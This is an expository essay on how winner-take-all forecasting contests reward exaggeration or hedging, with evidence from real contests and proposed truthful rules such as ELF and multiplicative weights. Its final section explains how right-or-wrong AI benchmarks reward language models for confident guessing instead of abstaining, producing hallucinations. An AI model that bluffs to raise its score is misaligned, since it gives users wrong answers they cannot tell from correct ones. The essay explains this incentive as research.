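The first two terms compare distances divided by √m. The all-50% report is ½ from any corner, while the hedged report is √(p*(1 − p*)) from the corners where f equals p*. The last term is a safety margin required for the proof, and it is large unless there are many questions. For p = 0.1, the first two terms leave only about 0.042, so the condition requires roughly 2,300 questions before any positive ε can satisfy it. Even for an informed forecaster who is almost certain of every answer, it requires about 900. (An aside in the paper gives 32 questions as enough for a bias of 0.9, which is the same case as 0.1, but this does not satisfy the paper's own condition.) The proof that no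 roughly honest equilibrium exists depends on this margin, but the advantage of hedging doesn't, as the example with 100 coins shows.

With 1,000 coins and p = 0.3, hedging can hardly improve the leader's chance of winning, because an honest leader facing honest rivals would lose far less than once in a billion contests. Monroe and colleagues measure how far reports are from beliefs, not how much a forecaster loses by being honest. A leader who cared only about the prize would still hedge for that tiny gain, but one with the mixed motives that Lichtendahl and Winkler describe would have little reason to. Reporting 40% instead of 30% would lower her score by 0.01 points per question, or 10 points over the contest.

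Monroe and colleagues conjecture that, with enough questions, the usual rule picks the best forecaster in some equilibrium, even if the reports are far from honest. That would be enough for an organizer who only wants to hire a good forecaster, but the reports still couldn't be relied on to tell whether the chance of a war is 30% or 40%.

### When two rivals stay nearly honest

Monroe and colleagues also prove that a contest between two closely matched forecasters can reward honesty. If a forecaster's reports on all but one question are fixed, her chance of winning follows an S-shaped curve as her score on the last question rises. The curve is flat at both ends, where she is almost certain to lose or to win, and nearly straight in the middle. When the other questions leave the outcome highly uncertain, the last question can move her only a short way along the middle of the curve. Each extra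 point of score there adds about the same amount to her chance of winning, so she has reason to maximize her expected score, which under the Brier score means reporting honestly.

The curve is never straight, so she may still misreport slightly. Let β be the slope of the line and e the largest gap between the line and the curve. Misreporting by δ lowers her expected score by δ² and, along the line, her chance of winning by βδ². The curve's departure from the line can offset at most 2e of that loss, so she never misreports by more than √(2e/β) on any question. As the number of questions m grows, this limit shrinks in proportion to 1/m^¼, provided the forecasters remain closely matched, so 16 times as many questions would halve it.

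The proviso is hard to meet. The difference between the two total scores must be uncertain, with a standard deviation above 4 points. It must also vary smoothly, which rules out cases where the forecaster knows exactly what her rival will report. Finally, each forecaster must think her chance of winning is roughly between 20% and 80%, so that she has a real chance if she reports honestly and no misreport would make her nearly certain to win.

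The contest must be long enough to meet the first requirement but not so long that it violates the last. Suppose the score difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.2. Over 400 questions, the total difference has a standard deviation of 4. If one forecaster is better by 0.01 points a question, she is ahead by 4 points on average and has an 84% chance of winning. Over 6,400 questions, she is ahead by 64 points on average with a standard deviation of 16, and her rival has almost no chance. Adding questions therefore leads two forecasters to report more honestly only if their skills are almost equal.

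### Which misreport to expect

Real contests usually have more than two entrants, and Monroe and colleagues think most have a group of good forecasters followed by a long tail of weaker ones. The good forecasters may be as closely matched as the two in the theorem, but each has to beat the best score among all the others. That puts her on the lower part of the S-shaped curve, where extra spread helps. Monroe and colleagues therefore expect skilled forecasters to exaggerate too, although they haven't proved it for more than two contestants.

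In contests on yes-or-no events, the usual prediction is that forecasters will exaggerate. This applies when there are very few questions, to anyone who is behind, and to good forecasters in a crowded field. Hedging is predicted only for a leader who is well ahead and knows it, and she gains less from it the further ahead she is. Near-honesty is predicted under the narrowest conditions, when two rivals have almost equal skill, there are plenty of questions, and there is real doubt about who will win.

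## What happens in real forecasting contests

Exaggeration is hard to detect in a real contest because the organizer sees what contestants report but not what they believe. But Andrew Landgraf, a statistician at the research organization Battelle, explained his strategy after winning a basketball forecasting contest in 2017. Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions, runs the contest every March. Entrants give a probability for every possible game in the US college tournament, and only the games actually played count toward their scores.

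Landgraf beat more than 440 competitors in a contest that gave prizes to the top five, according to Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*. He built one model of the games and another of what his rivals were likely to submit. In an interview that Witkowski and colleagues quote, he said he then "searched for the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize". For 2018, he estimated his chance of a top-three finish at about 4%, roughly six times that of a random entry in a field of 440.

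He didn't say how much his entry differed from his own beliefs, and one win is weak evidence that the method works. But a forecaster who only wanted the best expected score would not have needed to model his rivals.

The 2014 scores illustrate how tempting a gamble can be. The contest used a version of the log score, averaged over 63 games, in which lower is better. Lopez and Matthews, who won, report in *Building an NCAA mens basketball predictive model and quantifying its success* (2014) that they scored 0.530 and that 0.541 would have been good enough for fourth place. Suppose an entrant thinks a game is even but reports 99% for one team. Her score improves by 0.011, nearly the whole gap between first and fourth, if that team wins, and worsens by 0.062 if it loses. Each entrant could submit two entries and only the better one counted, so an entrant could guarantee the gain in one of them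 by backing opposite sides of an even first-round game.

In slides about entering the following year's contest, Arfa (2015) advised people to "gamble more" by adjusting a few games by hand, and said that most of the top and bottom teams had done so. Gambling should spread out scores and put more gamblers at both extremes, though this is one entrant's impression rather than a count.

*Who has the best probabilities* (MacKay, 2025) describes smaller football prediction contests that mathematicians at the University of York hold among themselves. During the 2010 World Cup, MacKay was leading with a few games to go, so he replaced his calculated probabilities with more cautious ones. These were almost exactly the bookmakers' probabilities, which the colleague in second place had been submitting throughout. When the department later switched to log scores, some players put all their probability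 on one outcome near the end and finished with a score of minus infinity.

MacKay concludes that organizers should collect all forecasts in advance, which stops contestants from reacting to the standings. But Landgraf had to submit his forecasts in advance, and he could still aim for the prize.

### What the contests pay for

Some contests reward everyone above a cutoff instead of a single winner. The Good Judgment Project, which forecast world events in a tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency, gave its top 2% of forecasters the title of "superforecaster" and paid for their travel to a conference.

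Metaculus divides its prize pools by score, under a rule described in *Introducing simpler fairer tournament scores*. A forecaster earns a Peer Score on each question, which compares her with the others who answered it. If her total is positive, she gets a share of the pool proportional to the square of that total. In some earlier tournaments, one user took more than 90% of the money. Metaculus also considered making shares proportional to the total itself, but *New tournament scoring trade offs decisions* explains that this would have given everyone a very small portion.

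Squaring the total still rewards risk. The average of a squared total equals the square of its average plus the square of its spread, so a forecaster can raise her expected share by making her total less predictable. This advantage shrinks as the number of questions grows. If her score on each question averages 2 points with a spread of 10, and outcomes are unrelated, the spread supplies about 43% of her expected squared total after 33 questions, 29% after 60 and 8% after 300.

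More than 4,500 people forecast on just 33 questions in the 2025 contest that Metaculus ran with the blog Astral Codex Ten, according to the blog's post *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest*. For the 2026 contest, the blog announced that only forecasts standing on 17 January would count towards the $10,000 prize pool.

Metaculus also holds tournaments for AI forecasting programs, or bots. Under its competition rules, the standard prize formula applies unless a contest's page says otherwise. Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* offered $58,000 across a four-month tournament and a series of two-week ones. It barred human involvement in the forecasts and allowed each user one prize-eligible bot, so a user could not back both sides with two entries. The main tournament had 297 scored questions and a $50,000 pool. At least 29 developers won prizes in the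 fall 2025 tournament, based on the number of winners who answered Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey what winners did*. The incentive to gamble should be stronger in the two-week tournaments, which by summer 2026 had about 60 questions and $1,000 in prizes each.

A flaw in a platform's scoring rule can also encourage misreporting. Sempere and Lawsen found one in 2021 at Good Judgment Open, where a forecast's weight depended on how long the question stayed open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, and otherwise the question runs for a year and the answer is no. The forecast for those two weeks determines the whole score if the event happens, but only 2/52 of it if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% therefore gets the best expected score by reporting 74%.

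On a similar site, a forecaster in the top 1% commented on one question that he would get "a lot of points" if the answer was yes. The question could resolve to no only after five years, when he probably wouldn't care. Such comments are rare, and most forecasters may never work out which false forecast would benefit them most. Sempere and Lawsen found a question about Thailand's prime minister on which early forecasts looked too high, but they doubted that anyone had inflated them deliberately.

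### Do economists exaggerate?

Economic forecasters have a much longer record. Researchers usually check whether unusually high forecasts tend to be too high, as the contest model predicts.

Marinovic and colleagues fitted a model with both contest and reputation motives to 1,318 forecasts of US growth that *Business Week* collected from 1972 to 2004. They estimated that forecasters put a weight of 0.27 on their private information, twice the honest weight of 0.13. If the public information pointed to 2% and a forecaster's own research to 4%, she would report 2.54% instead of 2.27%. In a pure contest, the weight would be about 0.32. The estimated weight on reputation was 0.5% and not clearly different from zero, although in this model a weight of about 1.3% would cancel the exaggeration.

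One reason to doubt these figures is that they imply a spread of about 1.5 percentage points among forecasts for the same year, but the average spread was 0.84. The forecasters agreed much more than the model implies, so they probably shared much of the information it treats as private. If they all overreacted to the same news, the model would count that as exaggeration, even though making the same mistake as everyone else doesn't make a forecaster stand out. The result is also less certain than 1,318 forecasts would suggest, because they cover only 33 years of outcomes.

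Other tests have given conflicting results. Marinovic and colleagues cite two 2006 studies, by Chen and Jiang and by Bernhardt and colleagues, which found that financial analysts exaggerated their differences from the consensus. Jegadeesh and Kim (2010) found signs of the opposite in share recommendations. Prices moved more when a recommendation was far from the consensus, as would be expected if analysts usually stay close to it and depart only for good reason.

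A more direct test is to compare forecasters with different incentives, as *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) does. In their model, forecasters with identical information still make different forecasts, because being the only one who is right brings more publicity. Using twenty years of US growth forecasts, they found that how far forecasters departed from the consensus varied by industry, as the model predicts. But forecasters in different industries may also differ in ways other than their incentives.

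Forecasters may also be bold because they know more. Clement and Tse (2005) found that analysts' bold forecasts were more accurate than those near the consensus, and that analysts with better records were bolder. Lamont (2002), however, found that older and more established forecasters made more extreme and less accurate forecasts. They may have had less reputation to protect, or they may have sincerely overrated their own judgment, which would produce the same pattern as a contest.

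Comparing anonymous and named surveys might help separate these explanations, because forecasters gain no publicity from a survey that withholds their names. Marinovic and colleagues found that forecasts in the Philadelphia Federal Reserve's anonymous survey were even more spread out than those in a survey that named its forecasters. This counts against publicity as the main cause, though forecasters often send the anonymous survey the same figures they prepared for publication.

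Laboratory experiments could settle more of this, but few have varied the prizes for forecasting. The experiments by Kirchler and colleagues and by Eriksen and Kvaløy varied the rewards for taking risks, not for stating probabilities. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports a much larger experiment that randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to prediction markets or polls. Both groups were ranked, so there was no unranked group for comparison. A direct test would give people the same evidence, pay some by Brier score and others only for finishing first, and compare the probabilities they report.

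### How often the best forecaster wins

Lopez and Matthews estimated the role of luck by simulating the 2014 basketball tournament 10,000 times and rescoring all 433 entries. When they assumed that one of their two entries gave the exact probability of every game, that entry won 16% of the time. Under the same assumption about their other entry, it won 12% of the time. Both chances are at least fifty times better than a random draw, but even a perfect forecaster would usually lose. When they assumed instead that the median of all the entries was correct, each of theirs won less than 1% of the time.

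The contest has since grown to 3,485 entries, according to LaRock's *Fail Better, Then Finish 21st* (2026). Even several years of results may not be enough to separate skill from luck at the top. *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026) describes a method that won gold medals between 2019 and 2025 more often than an average entrant would have, but the difference was not statistically significant.

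Luck matters even more when there are only a few questions. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a perfect forecaster against 30 rivals on five questions, using Metaculus's scoring at the time. The perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time, compared with about 10% by chance. Distorting two of its forecasts raised this to 17.3%.

MacKay's mathematics gives a rough estimate of how many questions it takes to tell two forecasters apart. If their reports typically differ by δ, the difference between their average Brier scores has a standard deviation of at most δ/√N after N questions. If one forecaster knows every true probability and the other is typically off by δ, the first has an expected lead of δ², which equals two standard deviations after 4/δ² questions. That is 400 questions if the weaker forecaster is off by 10 percentage points, and 1,600 if she is off by 5. MacKay won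 his own tournament by 0.002 over 64 matches. He thinks a margin of about 0.02 would have been convincing, and concludes that he was probably lucky.

Skill does show up over longer periods. Mellers and colleagues (2015), whom Aldous quotes, found that superforecasters stayed highly accurate across hundreds of questions for two years running. Winners who were merely lucky would have become less accurate. The project also put the superforecasters in elite teams, which may have helped. Even so, repeated success on new questions is much better evidence of skill than a single first place.

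### Does misreporting harm the organizer?

An organizer who mainly wants attention may not mind some misreporting. Witkowski and colleagues point out that one large prize attracts more interest than many small payments and is easier to pay out. They doubt that the $1 million Netflix offered for better film recommendations would have drawn as much attention if it had been split into small payments. An organizer who wants to hire the winner has more reason to worry, because luck and strategy both affect who wins.

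Contests can also waste effort and discourage cooperation. Entrants who spend time predicting their rivals have less time to forecast the events. One of Metaculus's top ten forecasters told Sempere and Lawsen about commenting less, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, because it was better not to share.

For an organizer who wants the forecasts themselves, the best defence of exaggeration is the result in *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* that it can bring the average forecast closer to the truth. In the growth example, it moved the average from 3% to 3.24%, when the truth was 4%. But if the organizer has honest forecasts and knows that they give the public figure of 2% half the weight, she can double the average's distance from 2% and get 4%. She could correct the contest forecasts in a similar way only if she knew how much everyone had exaggerated, which depends on how badly each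 of them wants to win.

With probabilities, the usual correction is to move the average further from 50%, for instance from 70% to 85%. The Good Judgment Project did this with great success. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* also found that statistical methods of combining forecasts improved on the simple average. This supports the reply that organizers need not rely on simple averages, but because the participants were competing for rank, it doesn't show how much better honest reports would have been. If forecasters have already exaggerated, moving the average further from 50% may push it too far.

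Exaggeration also improves an average forecast only when forecasters know different things. If a hundred forecasters see the same evidence, all correctly believe an event is 80% likely and all report 97%, their average is 97%. Anyone who relies on that average will expect to be wrong about 3% of the time but will be wrong about 20% of the time.

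## Contest rules that make honest forecasts pay

An organizer can remove the reason to exaggerate by paying every forecaster in proportion to her Brier score. Passing a rival then earns her nothing extra, so she again expects to earn the most by reporting the probabilities she believes.

Few organizers pay by score. One large prize gets more publicity and costs less to pay out, and Witkowski and colleagues add that a single transaction is sometimes simpler legally. Paying by score also spends most of the money on points that take no skill to earn. Someone who knows nothing can report 50% on every question and earn 0.75 points each time, while a perfect forecaster earns at most 1. The organizer could pay only for points above 0.75, but then forecasters who scored less would owe money. If the organizer waived those debts, forecasters would have less to lose by gambling.

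A fixed prize pool limits the organizer's total cost. Each of n forecasters starts with an equal share, which the organizer raises or lowers according to how her score compares with the average score of the others. A forecaster still expects to earn the most by reporting her true beliefs, but the payments are small. With 4,500 forecasters and a $10,000 pool, nobody could receive more than $4.44.

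### A lottery weighted by accuracy

Witkowski and colleagues turn these shares into lottery tickets for the whole prize. Their rule is the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism, or ELF, and it adapts a payment formula from Kilgour and Gerchak (2004). When the outcome of a question is known, the organizer works out every forecaster's Brier score, converts the scores into chances of winning, and draws one winner at random using those chances. Forecaster i wins with probability

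1/n + (1/n)(her score − the average score of the others).

These chances always sum to 1, because the n equal shares of 1/n sum to 1 and the adjustments cancel. Each forecaster's score counts once in her own favour and counts against each of the n − 1 others with a weight of 1/(n − 1), which also totals one. No chance can be negative, since a forecaster's chance ranges from 0, when she scores 0 and everyone else scores 1, to 2/n, when she scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

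In this formula, a forecaster's report affects her own score but not the average score of the others. She therefore has the best chance of winning when she maximizes her expected Brier score, which she does by reporting what she believes. Because this is true whatever the others do, ELF is a truthful mechanism.

Take the forecaster who believes 80% and faces a rival reporting 90%. If she is honest and the event happens, she scores 0.96 and the rival 0.99, so her chance of winning is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.96 − 0.99) = 0.485. If it doesn't happen, the scores are 0.36 and 0.19, and her chance is 0.585. By her own estimate she wins with probability

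0.8 × 0.485 + 0.2 × 0.585 = 0.505.

If she reports 95% instead, her chance of winning is about 50.4% when the event happens and 45.4% when it doesn't, or 49.4% overall. In a contest where the highest score wins, the same exaggeration raises her chance from 20% to 80%.

The lottery also stops forecasters from hedging out of fear of a bad score. Each forecaster either wins the prize or doesn't, and even the most cautious one prefers a higher chance of winning.

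A simpler lottery, in which each forecaster's chance of winning is proportional to their score, can reward exaggeration. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who thinks an event has a 50% chance of happening and faces a rival who reports 100%. If the event doesn't happen, the rival scores zero and she is certain to win, whether she reported 50% or 80%. If it does happen, her chance of winning is 0.75/1.75, or 43%, if she reported 50%, and 0.96/1.96, or 49%, if she reported 80%. She gains by exaggerating because her score is divided by a total that depends on the outcome. ELF avoids this by subtracting the rivals' scores instead of dividing by the total.

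Under ELF, a forecaster does best by reporting honestly even if she thinks her rivals know more than she does, which isn't true of some earlier rules. Suppose an organizer pays her the Brier score multiplied by a rival's reported probability. If she thinks the rival's report is unrelated to the outcome, the multiplier acts as a constant and she should be honest. But if she thinks the rival always knows the answer, she expects the rival to report 0% when the event won't happen, which would leave her with nothing. She should therefore report 100% whatever she believes.

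### What the lottery costs

In the example, honesty raises the forecaster's chance of winning only from 0.494 to 0.505, so the prize is still awarded almost at random. The same is true in larger contests. Kaggle's 2017 basketball contest had 442 entrants, so under ELF even a perfect forecaster would have had at most a 0.45% chance of winning, compared with 0.23% for an average one.

Adding more questions doesn't change the limit of 2/n. ELF averages each forecaster's chances across all the questions, which amounts to picking one at random and holding the lottery on that.

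Under ELF, more accurate forecasters always have a better chance of winning than less accurate ones. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, with one question and two forecasters, no truthful rule ever gives the more accurate forecaster a higher chance than ELF does, provided the rule treats both alike, responds smoothly to their reports and never favours the less accurate one. They also prove that no smooth, truthful rule that treats forecasters alike can always favour the one with the better expected log score, because a log score can fall without limit but a chance of winning can't fall below zero.

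### One lottery for each question

Their second rule, I-ELF (the I stands for "independent"), makes better use of many questions. The organizer holds a separate ELF lottery on each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries, breaking ties at random.

A small advantage in each lottery adds up over many questions. Suppose the true probability is 80% on every question, and one forecaster reports 80% while her only rival reports 90%. The forecaster who reports 80% wins each lottery with probability 50.5%. Her chance of winning the prize is about 54% with 100 questions and about 84% with 10,000. Witkowski and colleagues prove that the most accurate forecaster's chance approaches 100% as the number of questions grows, provided the outcomes are independent. Under the usual rule, if both forecasters were honest, the better one would win about 90% of the time with only 100 questions.

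I-ELF makes honest reporting the best strategy only if each forecaster believes the questions are unrelated, meaning that neither the outcome of one question nor her rivals' reports on it would change her mind about another. She can then treat each lottery separately. Winning one more lottery never hurts her and sometimes decides the prize, so she wants the best chance in every lottery, which she gets by reporting honestly.

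This argument fails when the questions are related. The lottery for one question affects whether she wins the contest only if the other lotteries leave her about level with the leader. In an election contest, she might expect that to happen mainly in years when incumbents lose everywhere. She would then do better to shade her forecast for an incumbent towards the probability that the incumbent wins in such a year.

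A forecaster may change her reports as earlier questions resolve, and the organizer can publish outcomes and reports along the way. The organizer must hold back only the lottery draws until all the forecasts are in, because a contestant who knew how many lotteries she had won would again have a lead to protect or a deficit to make up.

The main weakness appears in contests with many forecasters. In *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) consider one perfect forecaster against rivals who are certain and wrong every time. With 99 such rivals, she wins each lottery with probability 2%, and each rival wins with probability just under 1%. Over 100 questions she wins two lotteries on average, but at least one rival usually wins three or more, so she wins the contest less than one time in ten. Frongillo and colleagues prove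 that the number of questions I-ELF needs grows slightly faster than the number of forecasters, and that the same limit applies to a broad class of truthful rules that award one point per question by lottery.

### Borrowing a rule from machine learning

Frongillo and colleagues get round this limit by giving up exact honesty. They use a family of algorithms from online learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program repeatedly chooses which of several advisers to follow and adjusts its choice as results arrive. The best-known member is multiplicative weights. Used as a contest rule, it gives forecaster i a chance of winning proportional to

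e^(η × her total Brier score),

where η (eta) is a small positive number that the organizer chooses. Each extra point multiplies her odds against any given rival by e^η. If η is very large, the highest score almost always wins, as in an ordinary contest. If η is close to zero, everyone has nearly the same chance.

A small η keeps forecasters nearly honest because one question can move a forecaster only a short way along the curve that relates her score to her chance of winning, and a stretch that short is almost straight. Two evenly matched contestants are nearly honest under the usual rule for the same reason, but only if their scores stay close. Here the organizer guarantees a short stretch by choosing a small η. Frongillo and colleagues prove that, for η below 1/4, any report more than 4η from a forecaster's belief gives her a worse chance of winning than some other report, whatever her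 rivals say. With η at 0.0025, she should stay within one percentage point of her belief. The proof assumes that she wouldn't revise her beliefs after seeing her rivals' reports, an assumption that ELF does not require.

Guaranteeing that reports are close to forecasters' beliefs is stronger than making lying unprofitable. An organizer could make lying unprofitable by awarding the prize at random 99% of the time, but forecasters who gain almost nothing from lying may still lie. An organizer who wants to know which forecaster has the best beliefs needs reports that are close to what the forecasters believe.

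According to the formulas of Frongillo and colleagues, the following numbers of questions are enough to give a 95% chance that the winner's accuracy is within 0.1 of the best forecaster's. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average squared gap between a forecaster's beliefs and the true probabilities.

| Forecasters | I-ELF | Multiplicative weights | Highest score wins, if all are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
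| 10 | 30,000 | 120,000 | 1,100 |
| 100 | 440,000 | 170,000 | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 million | 210,000 | 2,000 |

Multiplicative weights works much better as the field grows. The number of questions it needs rises with the logarithm of the number of forecasters, and Frongillo and colleagues prove that no rule can improve on that rate, even one that uses everybody's true beliefs. They conclude that strategic behaviour does not increase the number of questions needed, up to constant factors. However, the constant factor here is about 110, and real contests have tens of questions. The target is also loose, because even if the best forecaster knew every true probability, a margin of 0.1 would allow a winner who was typically off by 32 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 0.01 multiplies the number of questions needed by 100.

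Proofs of this kind often require more questions than a contest needs, but multiplicative weights does need thousands. With η = 0.0025, the value used in the table, a forecaster facing 99 rivals tied with each other would need a lead of about 3,000 points to have a 95% chance of winning, and she can gain at most one point per question. If η were ten times as large, a lead of 300 points would be enough, but her reports would only be guaranteed to fall within 10 percentage points of her beliefs. Adding random noise to the total scores and then picking the highest works in much the same way.

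One can also use the formula for its original purpose, choosing which forecaster to follow before each new event. Frongillo and colleagues show that, with a suitable η, choosing among n forecasters this way over T events scores at most 2√(10T ln n) points worse than the beliefs of the best single forecaster. With 100 forecasters, the loss is at most 0.14 points per event over 10,000 events and 0.014 over a million.

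They leave open whether an exactly truthful rule could need as few questions as multiplicative weights.

### When the questions are related

Elections, sports tournaments and share prices all produce outcomes that move together, but the guarantees for picking a good forecaster assume that outcomes are independent. In the extreme case, when either every event happens or none does, a thousand questions contain no more information than one.

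*Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) gives a subtler example, in which a single coin toss decides whether every event has a 25% or 75% chance of happening. Before the toss, the correct probability for each event is 50%. But if one rival reports 25% for every event and another reports 75%, one of them will almost certainly beat the forecaster who correctly reports 50%, however many events there are.

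They therefore limit how far events can depend on each other. Each event may have a block of up to b events, including itself, that are strongly related to it. Learning the outcomes of all the events outside the block must change the event's probability by less than a small amount, c. In an election, the block might be all the races in one state, and c would allow for the small effect of the national mood.

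Under this condition, multiplicative weights still works with a smaller η. The proof requires

400b² ln(8n/δ)/ε²

questions, where ε is the accuracy margin and δ the acceptable chance of failure, and c must be ε/20. For 100 forecasters, a margin of 0.1 and a 95% chance of success, blocks of ten races would require about 39 million questions. The national mood could also shift each race by only half a percentage point, which rules out a landslide. The square of b may be more than necessary. If events come in separate blocks of ten identical outcomes, ten times as many questions should be enough, because each block then counts as one event.

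Plain ELF remains truthful however the events are related, but it remains close to a raffle too.

### Scoring forecasters against their best peers

*WOMAC* (short for "wisdom of the most accurate crowd") proposes a mechanism without a lottery. Srinivasan and colleagues show that a contest without randomness can reward honesty if it scores forecasters against the noiseless truth. Nobody knows the true probability of a yes-or-no event, so the mechanism estimates it from the forecasts.

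To score one forecaster on one question, WOMAC sets aside her reports and that question. It then finds the combination of the other forecasters' reports that best fits the outcomes of the remaining questions, and applies it to the question it set aside. Her loss is the squared gap between her report and this combined forecast, and the forecaster with the lowest total loss wins. Srinivasan and colleagues prefer a version that simply averages the reports of the most accurate peers, typically the top 5%.

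Suppose an event has a true probability of 5%, and it happens. A forecaster who said 6% has an ordinary loss of 0.88, while a much worse one who said 30% has a loss of only 0.49. If the best peers averaged 4%, the first forecaster's WOMAC loss is 0.0004 and the second's is 0.07, so the better forecaster has the lower loss.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested WOMAC on two past contests. They used 50 questions from the 2023 Astral Codex Ten contest, with the 1,683 people who answered all of them, and 58 questions from a US government-funded contest, with 304 active forecasters. They repeatedly drew between 5 and 40 questions at random, scored everyone by both methods, and checked which score better predicted ordinary Brier performance on ten other questions. WOMAC did better in both contests, though by less in the government-funded one, and its advantage shrank as the number of questions grew.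 In the Astral Codex Ten data, it made little difference whether the average included the top 5% or many more, or whether the contest had 100 forecasters or all 1,683.

This is good evidence that WOMAC measures skill more efficiently when questions are scarce, but it doesn't show whether WOMAC encourages honest forecasts, because the contestants made theirs under other rules. The honesty theorem applies to scoring against the true probabilities, and Srinivasan and colleagues have not proved it for scoring against an estimate built from peers' reports.

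Where contestants can guess or see what the best forecasters think, WOMAC may reward them for copying those forecasts and withholding their own information, which is what an organizer most wants. Srinivasan and colleagues think contestants are unlikely to predict their peers instead of the events, because WOMAC selects the peers for their accuracy against real outcomes. That protects the estimate from weak forecasters, and a contestant who has no idea what the best peers think may have no better guess than her own belief. But suppose she knows that they average 60%, and she has private evidence that the probability is 90%. Reporting 90% adds 0.09 to her WOMAC loss whatever happens, while reporting 60% adds nothing. The Brier score would instead favor the honest report, with an expected loss of 0.09 for reporting 90% and 0.18 for reporting 60%.

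### Choosing between the rules

| Rule | Is honesty the best strategy? | Does the best forecaster win? | Random? | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay everyone by Brier score | Yes, for the highest average payment | No single winner | No | Mostly laboratories |
| Highest score wins | No | Often, given many questions and honest reports | No | Standard |
| ELF | Yes | Chance of at most 2/n | Yes | None known |
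| I-ELF | Yes, if she thinks the questions are unrelated | Eventually, but slowly in large fields | Yes | None known |
| Multiplicative weights | Nearly, within 4η of belief | Someone close to the best does, after thousands of questions | Yes | None known |
| WOMAC | Unproved | Probably more often than under the standard rule when questions are few | No | Tests on past data |

Witkowski and colleagues note that ordinary spreadsheet software can run ELF and I-ELF even for very large contests, and I-ELF can also produce a full ranking by counting lottery wins. But Srinivasan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, as far as they knew, no meaningful competition had ever used ELF or the online-learning rule. They attribute this partly to the randomness. An organizer would have to tell the forecaster with the best score that someone else had won the lottery, and in a contest with a few dozen questions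 and hundreds of entrants, that would happen nearly every time.

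## How right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

An exam or AI benchmark (a fixed set of questions for comparing models) that marks every answer right or wrong gives the test-taker a reason to guess, even if nobody else takes it. In a forecasting contest, the reason to misreport comes from competing with other forecasters.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0. An answer with a probability q of being right earns

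q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q

points on average, and abstaining earns nothing, so answering is better whenever q is above zero. In the language of game theory, guessing dominates abstaining, because it never does worse and sometimes does better.

Kalai and colleagues give a short proof that some guess has a better expected score than "I don't know", even when the test-taker has no idea what to guess. Suppose there are N plausible answers and at least one is correct. Their chances of being right must add up to at least 1, so at least one of them has a chance of 1/N or more. For a stranger's birthday that is about 1 in 365, which still beats "I don't know". The proof makes no assumption about what the test-taker believes or how she reached her beliefs, so it also applies to a model that can search the web. If the search fails, the model must still choose between guessing and saying "I don't know".

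The proof assumes that "I don't know" is never the correct answer, which is not true of every benchmark. One question in BBQ, a test of social bias, describes a Christian and a Muslim who both fled the scene of a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is "I don't know."

### A hundred questions

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions. A model will answer 60 of them correctly and has a 10% chance of guessing correctly on each of the other 40. If it abstains on those 40, it scores 60 and makes no errors. If it guesses, on average it scores 64 and makes 36 errors.

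The guesser can't score below the abstainer, and it scores higher unless all 40 guesses fail, which happens only about 1.5% of the time. On average, its score is four points higher, but its users get 40 extra answers, of which 36 are wrong, and nothing distinguishes these guesses from the 60 good answers.

Guessing can also hide a lack of knowledge. A model that is certain of only 57 answers and guesses the other 43 averages about 61 points, so it usually outranks the more knowledgeable model that abstains.

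### Where the false answers come from

Language models give false answers because they don't know everything and have learned to answer even when they don't know. Kalai and colleagues explain hallucinations, plausible falsehoods stated with confidence, by looking at the two main stages of training.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Their main theorem compares generating statements with the simpler task of sorting them into valid and invalid ones. Any model can do the sorting, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. The theorem says, roughly, that

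share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × share of statements sorted wrongly.

A model can learn to tell good spelling from bad because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none. If a person's birthday never appeared in its training text, the model cannot tell the true date from the 364 false ones, and will often generate a false one even if that text contained no mistakes.

The share of facts that appear only once in the training text gives an estimate of how often this happens. Kalai and colleagues adapt an idea of Alan Turing's, that the facts seen once indicate how many others the text has missed. If 20% of the birthday statements in the text appear only once, then about 20% of further statements from the same source would concern people whose birthdays the text never gave. The model may have memorized every birthday it read, but for these people it can only guess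 a date. It rarely abstains, because pretraining rewards it for imitating the text, which usually gives a date in such places. The model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It makes few such errors on country capitals, because the text repeats them many times.

### Why the guesses might survive

In the second stage, post-training, developers adjust the model's behavior, partly to remove these errors. They can succeed despite the theorem by teaching the model to abstain, so the theorem doesn't explain the guesses that remain. Kalai and colleagues attribute those guesses to the way developers and the public grade models.

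"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares two hypothetical models. Model A signals its uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates. Model B is the same except that it always guesses when unsure. Model B gets the higher score on any benchmark that gives no credit for abstaining. Developers use such scores to choose training data, model designs and algorithms, so they will tend to keep choices that produce models like B.

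According to the same argument, adding a good test for hallucinations would not change the incentive to guess much, because a model that stops guessing loses points on almost all the other tests. By contrast, one extra test can stop a model from beginning too many replies with "Certainly", because dropping the word doesn't lower its scores on the others.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks that appeared on four well-known public leaderboards in June 2025 to see how many reward guessing. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science; SWE-bench, which tests repairs to real software; and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. The tenth, WildBench, uses another language model to rate replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and a 5 or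 6 for a fair reply with some false claims, so a bluff may still score higher than an honest "I don't know". Several of the ten use language models as graders, which sometimes mark wrong answers as correct and so slightly increase the reward for bluffing.

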